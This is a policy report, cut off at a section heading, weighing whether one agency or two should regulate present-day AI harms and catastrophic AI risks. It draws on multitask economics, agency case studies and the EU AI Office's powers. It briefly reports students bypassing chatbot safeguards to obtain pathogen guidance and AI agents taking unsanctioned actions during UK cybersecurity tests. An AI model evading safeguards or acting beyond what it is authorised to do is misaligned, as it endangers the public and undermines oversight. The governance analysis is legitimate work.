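# Present-Day AI Harms and Catastrophic AI Risks: One Agency or Two?

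## The two missions and the ways governments assign them

Governments that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) pursue two broad missions. One is to address present-day harms, the injuries that AI already causes to identifiable people, such as discrimination, deception, privacy breaches and sexual deepfakes. The other is to address catastrophic risk, the chance that an advanced AI system contributes to mass death or very large damage because someone misuses it or it escapes human control. Some governments give both missions to one public body, and others divide them. A single body may neglect one mission, while separate bodies may duplicate work or leave gaps.

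Amazon's hiring tool is a standard example of a present-day harm. The company trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and the tool learned to exclude women. In 2015, Amazon dropped its plan to automate hiring. A common example of a catastrophic risk is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students explored whether chatbots could help untrained people create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Within an hour, they had bypassed the chatbots' safeguards and obtained four candidate pathogens, with guidance on producing them. Both cases appear in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a May 2025 hearing. The paper covers both automated decision systems, which score or classify people to guide decisions about them,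 and frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

A California law of September 2025, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Present-day harms have no such threshold, and can be as small as one wrongly rejected applicant.

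### Five differences between the missions

Present-day harms are frequent because the systems behind them make many routine decisions. Hundreds of US hospitals used a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a 2021 study found that it missed two thirds of cases. A supervisor of such tools can expect steady complaints. Catastrophes, if they come at all, will be few, and a supervisor could do years of good work without seeing one. In May 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee still described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote". That description is now dated. In July 2026 British government testers recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) in 122 runs of cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security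 Incidents*. They found no resulting real-world harm.

The two missions also rely on different evidence. An investigator who suspects bias can compare outcomes between groups. The news organisation ProPublica did this in 2016 with COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. A regulator still has to choose a definition of fairness. The data journalism professor Meredith Broussard counts about 21 mathematical definitions, and an algorithm that satisfies one is unlikely to satisfy another. For catastrophic risk there are hardly any outcomes to compare, so testers have to infer danger from what a model can do in an experiment. Governments face what the International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in January 2025, called an "evidence dilemma", in which early action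 may turn out to be unnecessary but waiting for proof may leave no time to act.

Companies also hold much of the relevant evidence. Hadfield (2026) pointed out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that researchers and regulators can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but they cannot reproduce the largest AI models. Governments know little about those models beyond what developers have chosen to disclose. Policymakers also tend to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to measure, according to the legal scholar Noam Kolt.

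The two missions need some of the same skills. Both need machine-learning engineers, who are the people a joint agency could most usefully share, or most easily move from one mission to the other. An auditor of a hiring tool reads code, runs statistical tests and examines training data, and also needs to know employment law. Testers of frontier models rely on red-teaming, in which specialists, who may be virologists, chemists or hackers, attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some of them need security clearance. When Britain founded its testing institute, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued for a public body partly because only governments can run evaluations touching on national security, which require very sensitive knowledge. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records that the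 US testing centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for work in classified environments.

Supervisors also step in at different points. Bias in hiring depends on the employer, the applicants and how the score is used, so it makes sense to examine the deployed product. New York City, for instance, requires annual independent audits of automated hiring tools. A model that can help build a weapon is dangerous in any product that gives people access to it, so supervisors would want to test it before release. Hadfield compares such models to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the appliances that use it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took the opposite view when he vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models in 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large models, whether or not anyone used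 them in high-risk settings.

The two missions correspond only loosely to points of intervention, however. Sexual deepfakes are a present-day harm, but the ability to make them comes from the model, and testing a model before release can miss harms that users cause soon afterwards. In a House of Commons debate in May 2026, which Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that pre-release analysis by the British institute had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images.

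Finally, the two missions use different legal tools. Discrimination and consumer law mostly acts after an injury. Someone complains, an authority establishes what happened, and the company pays or changes its practice. Newer proposals add individual rights. AB 1018, a 2025 California bill, would let people opt out of an automated decision, correct the data behind it and appeal the result. Compensation is a poor remedy for mass death, so laws on catastrophic risk focus on precaution and early warning. California's 2025 law on these risks requires large developers to publish how they manage them. It also requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Hadfield proposes a national register of frontier models. Commercial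 buyers would have to check that a model was on it, so the government could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration.

### Why the line does not run between "now" and "later"

People often describe the two missions as "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these labels mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain the effects are, and how extreme. For example, a crude scoring system in use today might entrench inequality for generations, so neither label fits it well. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) raises two further objections to the usual vocabulary. Failures of control may cause significant harm within a decade, so "long term" is probably inaccurate, and people who face a biased policing tool have good reason to consider it a safety issue.

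Fraud and cyberattacks are the clearest cases of overlap. Criminals already use cloned voices in financial scams, and consumer protection agencies routinely handle fraud. But California's definition of catastrophic risk also includes cyberattack, extortion and theft, even "theft by false pretense", if a frontier model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident costs more than $1 billion. The same autonomous fraud could therefore fall outside or inside the definition depending on how much it costs, and nobody watching its early stages could be sure which.

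Sorting risks by cause produces yet another division. The International AI Safety Report grouped deepfake pornography, voice scams, cyberattacks and biological attacks under malicious use, and bias and loss of control under malfunctions, so each category contains some of both missions. The distinction between the missions still has some use, since a hiring tool and a weapons-capable model call for different work, but a law that divides them between agencies has to specify who handles the cases in the middle. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2021 paper on AI policy, calls the near-term/long-term split "fuzzy" and warns that a perceived distinction can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

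### Three arrangements and four existing bodies

A joint agency is responsible for both missions. A split arrangement gives them to separate bodies, such as a consumer protection agency and a frontier safety regulator. In a third design, one body supervises AI models, and others supervise AI systems, the products and services that companies build on those models. Four existing bodies come up repeatedly in the debate, and they differ sharply in what they can require companies to do.

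- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can issue orders: since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able, through the Office, to demand information and access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).
- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, researches the risks of advanced AI and tests models, but it cannot compel companies to take part or to fix what it finds, as Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, points out.
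- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, can also only test; its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which carries its new name, describes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
- The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, can investigate companies and issue orders against unfair or deceptive practices, including those that involve AI.

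The EU mainly divides the work by the kind of AI being regulated. The AI Office deals with general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can do many kinds of task, while national authorities take on other AI systems within their borders, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. This does not fully separate the two missions, because the risks the AI Act attaches to the most capable models include risks to fundamental rights as well as to safety. The AI Office is therefore itself a joint agency when it regulates models. Any government that divides the work this way will face the same overlap, because one model can discriminate against job applicants and also help someone make a weapon.

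Britain also divides the work by object, but only the existing regulators have binding powers. In an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, then a minister in the technology department, said that nearly all AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Existing regulators do that work. The AI Security Institute, which had tested over 30 models by then, supplies evidence and suggests mitigations. A reorganisation in July 2026 separated the subjects further. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, powers over online safety went to the culture department, and the Office for Equality and Opportunity moved from the Cabinet Office to the housing ministry.

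The United States comes closest to a split by mission, with CAISI testing for security risks and the FTC policing deception. Security orders can still come from elsewhere in government. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to two of its models, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. Anthropic cut off access for all its customers to be sure of complying, and the controls stayed in place until 1 July. Washington can therefore do more about a frontier model than CAISI's formal powers suggest. Proposals for a separate regulator of such models are now under discussion in both countries.

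### What would count as crowding out

The main worry about a joint agency is crowding out, in which either mission loses staff, money, attention or legal force because the agency also pursues the other. The cause is hard to establish, because a mission can also shrink for unrelated reasons, such as a legislature cutting the agency's whole budget or a court striking down one of its rules. A minister may also remove a subject from the agency's remit, the set of tasks assigned to it, but this political decision is crowding out only if the minister made it to free the agency for its other work. A convincing case would show that one mission shrank while the other grew within the same agency, and that the two changes were connected, for example by an instruction to reassign staff. The case would be stronger if a comparable agency with a single mission had suffered no such loss over the same period.

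Staff numbers are the most direct sign of an agency's priorities. Organisation charts, job advertisements and answers to parliamentary questions can show how many people work on each mission, although engineers who work on both are hard to assign to either. Budgets can reveal a shift in priorities before it affects any cases, provided the agency publishes more than a single total.

The number of cases opened under each mission is easy to misread. Discrimination is common and catastrophe is rare, so a joint agency that treated its missions equally would still open many more discrimination cases, and a single investigation of a frontier developer might take as much work as dozens of them. It is more informative to compare each mission's cases with its own workload, which is complaints received for present-day harms and new frontier models for catastrophic risks. Bodies that only test have no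 cases, but they do report evaluations, of which CAISI had completed more than 40 by May 2026. Such a total is of little use unless the body also discloses what each evaluation looked for.

Delayed rules are another sign, especially when an agency publishes guidance for one mission on time but misses deadlines for the other. Legislators sometimes postpone rules themselves, so an observer has to check who caused the delay.

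All of this is harder to see for catastrophic risk. People who suffer discrimination can complain publicly that an agency ignored them, but neglect of a catastrophic risk may have no victims until the disaster happens. Secrecy adds to the difficulty. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, and the underlying reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Even legislators can struggle to get access. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the director of the AI Security Institute that it had requested a meeting almost two months earlier and received confirmation only that week. When a body like this appears to be doing little about catastrophic risk, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is neglecting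 the risk or keeping its work confidential.

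## How one mission takes time and money from another

One mission can crowd out another even when nobody at the agency wants to neglect either. Economists trace this to incentives. People with several tasks tend to favour work that others can measure, because they earn credit for it more easily. Political scientists put more weight on an agency's culture and the professions it recruits from. Both explanations come from research on older organisations, and neither applies straightforwardly to an AI regulator.

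### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the economic explanation its standard form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples was a dispute over paying American teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to concentrate on the basic skills tested and spend less time on creative thinking and writing. Simpler models could not represent this disagreement because their worker had only one task.

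Suppose a teacher puts effort t1 into basic skills and t2 into higher-order thinking. The school values both but can measure only the first, through test scores that reflect t1 plus some luck. It pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. Effort places a burden on the teacher, C(t1, t2), and each further unit of effort adds more to that burden than the last.

The teacher works on basic skills until the bonus for doing more no longer justifies the extra effort. Teaching higher-order thinking is unmeasured and earns no bonus, but Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so the teacher still teaches it until doing more would be a burden. If the school raises the bonus, the teacher works harder on basic skills. If the two tasks draw on the same time and energy, that extra work makes higher-order thinking more tiring to teach, so the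 teacher does less of it, even though the school values it as much as before.

The size of the fall depends on how closely the tasks compete. Let C12 be the amount by which an extra unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. C11 and C22 are the amounts by which an extra unit of t1 or t2 raises its own marginal cost. Each additional unit of effort on basic skills then displaces C12/C22 units of effort on higher-order thinking, and the best bonus for the school is:

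α = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / [1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)]

B1 and B2 are what one more unit of each kind of teaching is worth to the school. The top of the fraction is the gain from extra basic skills minus the loss from the thinking skills they displace. The bottom reduces the bonus when luck has a large effect on test scores (σ²) or the teacher dislikes risk (r). If the displaced teaching is worth more than the gain, the school does best to pay no bonus.

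In a stricter version of the model, effort is fully interchangeable between tasks, and any bonus for the measured task draws all effort away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this version to explain why home renovation contracts seldom penalise delay. Homeowners can easily measure lateness but not care or helpful advice, and a builder with a deadline bonus would skimp on the care and advice. A builder on a fixed fee has no reason to prefer one task and is willing to follow the owner's wishes.

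Another remedy is to redesign the jobs. In the model, an employer with two workers and many small tasks does best to give one worker all the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other all the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak rewards. This is the closest the theory comes to an argument for separate agencies. The result depends on the employer being free to regroup tasks and on no task making another easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that real tasks cannot always be separated, and that their model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed".

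In the general model, work on one task can make the other easier. C12 is then negative, and a reward for one task increases effort on both. Crowding out is therefore likely in a joint agency only to the extent that its missions compete for the same resources.

### How far the model fits a public agency

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this reasoning to US federal agencies, treating the agency as the worker and Congress as the employer. He concluded that agencies will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even if officials want what Congress wants and no industry has captured them. Congress cannot be sure of their motives, so it monitors results, which gives officials a reason to produce results it can see.

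The model fits government agencies only loosely. Governments rarely pay officials by results, and civil service rules make it hard to dismiss them or cut their pay. Congress can instead hold hostile hearings, change an agency's budget or alter its jurisdiction, and a president can block its rules or remove its political appointees. These measures take up politicians' time, so rewards and punishments arrive irregularly. They also usually affect the whole agency. The model is better at predicting which way an agency will drift than how far. Biber also treated Congress as the only employer, which he called a simplification. An AI regulator would answer to ministers, legislators, courts and the public, and they might not all reward the same mission.

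It is also unclear which AI mission is easier to measure, and so which one a joint agency would neglect. Present-day harms produce a steady flow of complaints to count, which suggests that the agency would neglect catastrophic risk. But it can also easily count the frontier models it has tested, as the British and American testing bodies already do, and a rejected applicant who never learns that an algorithm was biased will not complain. A minister who asked every month how many models the agency had tested, and never asked about discrimination, would push it to neglect present-day harms.

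### Dividing 100 hours

A small calculation shows how sensitive an agency's priorities could be. Suppose that it has 100 staff hours to divide between present-day harms (h1) and catastrophic risk (h2), and that it wants as much credit as possible from legislators and the public. Its total credit is:

√h1 + p√h2, where h1 + h2 = 100

Because of the square roots, the first few hours on a mission earn more credit than later ones. The number p is the credit for work on catastrophic risk relative to work on present-day harms. At p = 1 the two earn equal credit, and below 1 work on present-day harms earns more.

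The agency gains by moving hours from one mission to the other until an extra hour earns the same credit on both. An extra hour on present-day harms earns 1/(2√h1), and an extra hour on catastrophic risk earns p/(2√h2). Setting these equal gives √h2 = p√h1, or:

h2 = p² × h1

If p = 0.5, catastrophic risk gets 20 hours and present-day harms get 80. If a frightening incident then raises p to 2, catastrophic risk gets 80 hours and present-day harms get 20. Either mission can therefore crowd out the other, and the same agency could neglect each in turn. The ratio of hours depends on the square of p, so a fourfold rise in relative credit changes the ratio sixteenfold.

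This is only an illustration, and nobody has measured p for an AI regulator. The square roots also ensure that each mission keeps some hours, which is not guaranteed in a real agency. The illustration is useful because it distinguishes credit from importance. A legislature might consider the missions equally important and want 50 hours for each, while its agency spends 80 hours on whichever one has been in the news.

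Shared work reduces the competition between the missions. Suppose 20 of the 100 hours go into testing tools that serve both missions equally well, so those hours count toward both. With p = 0.5, the agency would put 76 of the remaining hours into present-day harms and 4 into catastrophic risk. Including the shared hours, present-day harms would get 96 hours and catastrophic risk 24. Both missions get more hours than they would without shared work, although the imbalance remains. Separate agencies could keep this benefit only by sharing the tools.

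### Culture and dominant professions

In the calculation, the agency changes course as soon as p changes. Real agencies are often slower, and some keep to an old mission for decades after a legislature has added new ones. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), a study of US government agencies, the political scientist James Q. Wilson found that agencies often narrow the goals Congress gives them. The Federal Bureau of Investigation, for example, long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings rather than drug distribution and other organised crime. As Biber recounts, robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, and drug cases carried a risk of corruption and scandal. Wilson also saw benefits in narrowing, since a focused mission can improve morale and performance.

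Biber gives several reasons why an agency may come to focus on a narrow mission. Agencies often pay less than private employers, so they recruit people who believe in a particular cause. Managers may replace a vague goal with a narrower one, and hire from a profession trained to achieve it, so that they can tell who is doing well. An agency may also have had one goal for so long that its staff see goals added later as secondary.

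His main case is the US Forest Service. An 1897 law required the national forests to protect water and supply timber. In the 1950s more than 90 percent of the service's professional staff were foresters, trained to manage land for timber. Congress formally added recreation, wildlife and other uses in 1960, and in 1976 it required the service to maintain plant and animal diversity. Timber production still kept rising through the late 1970s and the 1980s. Some of the service's planning software required a minimum harvest regardless of the effect on other resources.

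The service was also slow to collect information that might have changed its priorities. Biologists began to warn in the 1970s that logging threatened the spotted owl, but the service took years to gather data on the bird. In 1991 congressional auditors found that it regularly failed to do the wildlife monitoring it had promised in its plans. An agency in this position has little evidence that it is neglecting a mission, partly because it has not collected the data.

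Biber attributes only part of this to culture. The White House and congressional appropriations committees pressed the service to cut more timber, and timber sales helped fund its budget. Its priorities began to shift in the later 1980s and 1990s, partly because it had recruited from a wider range of professions. This history suggests that a joint AI agency's first recruits could influence it for a long time. An agency staffed mainly by virologists and security specialists might treat hiring discrimination as a side issue, and one staffed mainly by equality lawyers might treat biological weapons that way.

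Legislators could accept this tendency and tell an agency to put its core mission first. Lee (2019), a legal scholar, warns that such a rule would encourage selective attention within the agency. Congress could instead give each new problem to an agency whose core mission suits it, or create a new agency, but either choice would also have significant drawbacks.

### A comparison of 144 US agencies

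The Forest Service may be an unusual case, so it helps to compare many agencies. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a Harvard dissertation that became a book in 2017, covers 144 US federal agencies. Carrigan calls 38 of them multiple-purpose regulators because they combine regulation with a separate function, such as making grants or providing services. To measure performance, he used scores that the White House budget office gave to nearly all federal programmes between 2002 and 2008, taking only the part that rated, from 0 to 100, whether a programme had achieved its goals.

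He also used federal staff surveys from 2006 and 2008, which asked employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals. The averages were as follows.

| Type of agency | Number | Score for achieving goals | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Only regulatory programmes | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
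| Both kinds of programme | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Multiple-purpose regulators scored about 9 points below the average for all other agencies, which was 56.9. If the two groups performed equally well, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. After Carrigan adjusted for agencies' funding and political leanings, the gap was about 9.5 points. He adjusted for political leanings because officials in George W. Bush's administration assigned the scores, and agencies with more conservative reputations received higher ones.

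These results support the general worry about agencies with several purposes, but they fit less well with the idea that one mission takes time and money from another. Within the 38 mixed agencies, regulatory programmes scored 49.0 on average and other programmes 48.2. If regulation usually lost out to other work, its programmes should have scored clearly lower. Carrigan concluded that these agencies do equally poorly at both kinds of work.

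However, averages can hide crowding out. The two averages could be almost equal even if some agencies neglected regulation and others neglected their grants or services. The scores also measure whether programmes met their goals, not how much time or money went into them. They are evidence against the claim that agencies always neglect regulation in favour of other missions, but they don't show what happened inside any particular agency.

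Carrigan's 2017 book *Structured to Fail?* offers two explanations for the poor results of multiple-purpose regulators. One is goal ambiguity, where employees become unsure which goals matter and how their work contributes to them. The other is lost collaboration. To reduce ambiguity, managers usually separate the groups that pursue competing goals, by giving them different reporting lines or putting them in different cities. Staff then have a clearer purpose, but they no longer share information that both groups need. Multiple-purpose regulators still performed worse after Carrigan accounted for ambiguity, and he attributes this to lost collaboration.

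Carrigan does not conclude that governments should always split agencies with competing missions, because two goals may conflict while the daily tasks behind them depend on each other. For example, an environmental study can inform both a decision to lease an area for drilling and the safety rules that apply there. His *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) presents a mathematical model in which a single agency with competing missions can outperform two separate ones if their tasks need enough coordination. Joint agencies may therefore perform worse on average than agencies with a simpler job, yet better than two separate agencies would at the same work.

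### The Minerals Management Service

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which until 2010 regulated offshore drilling in the United States, leased offshore areas to oil companies, and collected the government's share of revenue from oil and gas on federal land. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig led to a spill of several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Many commentators blamed the agency's structure, because strict safety rules could reduce production and therefore revenue, some of which MMS could use to cover its own budget. Ken Salazar, the secretary of the interior, said the agency's missions conflicted and announced within about a month of the explosion that he would divide the agency into three.

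Carrigan found that this account fitted the history poorly. MMS was created in response to the failures of a divided system. Before 1982 the US Geological Survey collected oil and gas revenue, and a government commission found that poor collection and theft were costing several hundred million dollars a year. The commission thought the survey's scientific focus made it poorly suited to collecting money, which is another example of a dominant profession neglecting an added task. Offshore work was also divided between the survey and the Bureau of Land Management. The House Appropriations Committee complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars" and supported the decision to combine these functions.

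MMS also put revenue collectors and safety regulators in separate divisions, and most of the revenue operation was near Denver, far from the Gulf. But leasing and safety regulation both belonged to the offshore division, so a conflict between developing oil fields and regulating them remains plausible.

Government investigators had found other reasons for weak oversight. In one Louisiana office, staff accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from offshore companies. An employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and that some had known people in the industry all their lives. Such friendships could have weakened inspections even if another agency had collected the revenue.

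Carrigan says that political and public pressure strongly influences which mission an agency favours, and that neglect of regulation is "not a foregone conclusion". In the hundred-hour example, too, outside credit determines how the work is divided. Dividing an agency may therefore do little if politicians still want more drilling. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), he spoke of the need to resist the urge to reorganise an agency after a disaster.

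### Why two protective missions are a different case

MMS had to both promote and restrain oil production. A body that addresses both present-day harms and catastrophic risk, as the EU AI Office does when it regulates models, has two reasons to restrain the same companies and no built-in reason to help them grow. Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), suggests that this difference matters. Agencies with more programmes performed worse, but largely because they were more likely to have to support the same targets through one programme and restrain them through another.

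The earlier statistics, which compare agencies that combine regulation with other work to agencies that do not, support the same conclusion. A joint AI agency that only regulated would belong with the 11 purely regulatory agencies, which had the highest average score. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the group is small and the comparison does not separate regulators with one protective mission from those with several. If the agency also ran a research programme or promoted the AI industry, it would belong with the lower-scoring group.

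Two missions can both protect the public and still require an agency to treat the same company differently. Testers who rely on voluntary access to unreleased models need developers to cooperate, and a developer might be less willing to do so if the same agency were investigating it for deceiving consumers. Officials might then pursue the deception case less forcefully to keep their access. They would have less reason to do so if the agency had legal power to demand access.

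Two protective missions also compete for staff, money and senior officials' time, whether or not their aims conflict. The US Coast Guard and the UK's former Financial Services Authority are closer comparisons here than MMS, because each had more than one protective task. The multitask model fits this competition better than Carrigan's work does, since it assumes only that an hour spent on one task can't be spent on the other.

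### Public concern and agency time

Some critics make a similar argument in public debate, saying that stories about AI destroying humanity draw attention away from the harm it already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online survey experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed some participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about different risks. The sample was 10,800 people, according to an announcement by Hoes reproduced in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

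Participants worried more about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about existential risk. Headlines about catastrophe raised their concern about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Gilardi said public debate should not be "either-or". The experiments are good evidence against the claim that frightening stories automatically make people care less about discrimination or misinformation, but months of news coverage might have effects that a short experiment would miss.

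The survey findings also leave the question about agencies open, because a person can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but an agency with a fixed staff can add hours to one mission only by taking them from the other.

The pattern that Hoes and Gilardi found could itself produce crowding out. Suppose the credit an agency earns reflects public concern. Frightening headlines raise concern about catastrophic risk without changing concern about present-day harms, so the relative credit p rises. If p goes from 0.5 to 1, the agency in the earlier example cuts its work on present-day harms from 80 hours to 50.

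A larger budget could prevent the loss. At p = 1 the agency would need 160 hours in total to keep 80 on present-day harms, and at p = 2 it would need 400. Public alarm might persuade a legislature to provide some of the extra money, and both missions could then grow. Separate agencies would still compete to some extent, because the legislature could cut one budget to fund the other. But that cut would have to appear in a published budget, whereas the head of a joint agency could move staff between missions with an internal memo.

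## The EU AI Office: powers, staff and first cases

The EU AI Office is a joint agency with binding powers. It supervises the developers of the most capable AI models and, since the summer of 2026, many of the products those developers sell. About half of its staff work in other teams, most of which fund or promote AI. Its enforcement powers over models began on 2 August 2026, so there are only four months of evidence about how it balances its work.

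### Who supervises what

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It gives the Commission exclusive responsibility for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission exercises through the AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems that EU institutions use.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act, moved part of this work from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. The original Act gave the Office some role in supervising AI systems that developers build on their own models. The Omnibus makes the Office the only supervisor of those systems, including when two companies in the same corporate group develop the model and the system. It also makes the Office responsible for AI systems that form part of a very large online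 platform or search engine, which the EU designates under its Digital Services Act for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Some systems stay with national authorities even if the same company developed the model:

- systems related to products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery
- systems for running critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
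- systems that police forces, border authorities and some financial institutions provide
- systems for use in the administration of justice.

The Office's exclusive role covers the company that provides a system, but usually not its customers. If an employer uses a chatbot to sort job applications, the AI Office supervises the chatbot's developer and a national authority supervises the employer. The table applies these rules to some typical cases.

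| Product | Supervisor of the company that provides it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose AI model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company that developed the model | AI Office |
| An AI assistant inside a very large social network | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that a start-up builds on another company's model | National authority |
| A medical device that contains AI | National authority |

The body that supervises frontier models therefore now handles many present-day harms too. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and companies must label deepfakes. The Act also bans systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or score them unfairly. The AI Office enforces all these rules against the systems in its remit. Grok, the chatbot that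 British MPs discussed in connection with sexualised images, uses its owner's model and runs inside the social network X, so it appears to fall within that remit on both grounds.

Even within one institution, staff cannot always share what they learn. When a system belongs to a very large platform, it is first assessed under the Digital Services Act, which Commission staff outside the AI Office enforce. They may ask the AI Office for its opinion. But under the Omnibus, officials can use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

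The Omnibus also gives national authorities a way to press the Office if it neglects a case. An authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the Office to look into it. The Office then has four months to say that it will act or explain why it won't. The procedure applies to systems, not models, so it mainly protects work on present-day harms.

Members of the public can complain too, but again only about systems. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the general complaints tool covers only matters within the Office's exclusive remit. Separate channels take concerns about models from whistleblowers at AI companies and from businesses that build on the models. The Office can therefore expect more outside pressure over a deceptive chatbot than over a model with dangerous capabilities, unless an incident makes the model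 notorious.

### Powers over model developers

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists the Office's powers over model developers in the order officials would normally use them, from least to most severe.

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. It can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request, according to Article 91 as reproduced by Better Regulation.

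If the answers are not enough, or the panel warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access evaluators can have. They may ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that host it. They may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it, and can have as much access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators are testing. When it chooses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months.

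The Office can then require a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a particular risk or, in the most serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. In an emergency, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before completing a full investigation if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial look at the evidence suggests that the developer has broken the Act.

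Fines are the last step in enforcement. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which Christoph estimates could exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A developer can also be fined for obstruction alone. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, said that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation would be enough. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to act, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

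The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the Office's formal powers for cases in which discussion is not enough. It adds that in this respect "nothing changes in August". Most of the Office's supervision of models will therefore take place in private meetings, so a count of its formal cases would understate that work.

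The power to demand access still matters in those meetings, because it makes the Office less dependent on developers' goodwill to test their models. In the first half of 2026, the Commission spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told the European Parliament that developers would have to answer requests and give access where necessary from August. The Office now has less reason to be lenient on one mission to secure cooperation on the other, although its preference for dialogue preserves some of that incentive.

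For AI systems in its remit, the Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with EU law. The Office can inspect premises, impose fines and withdraw a system from the market. Once the rules on high-risk systems apply, developers must also report serious incidents involving those systems to the Office.

### Staff and the third mission

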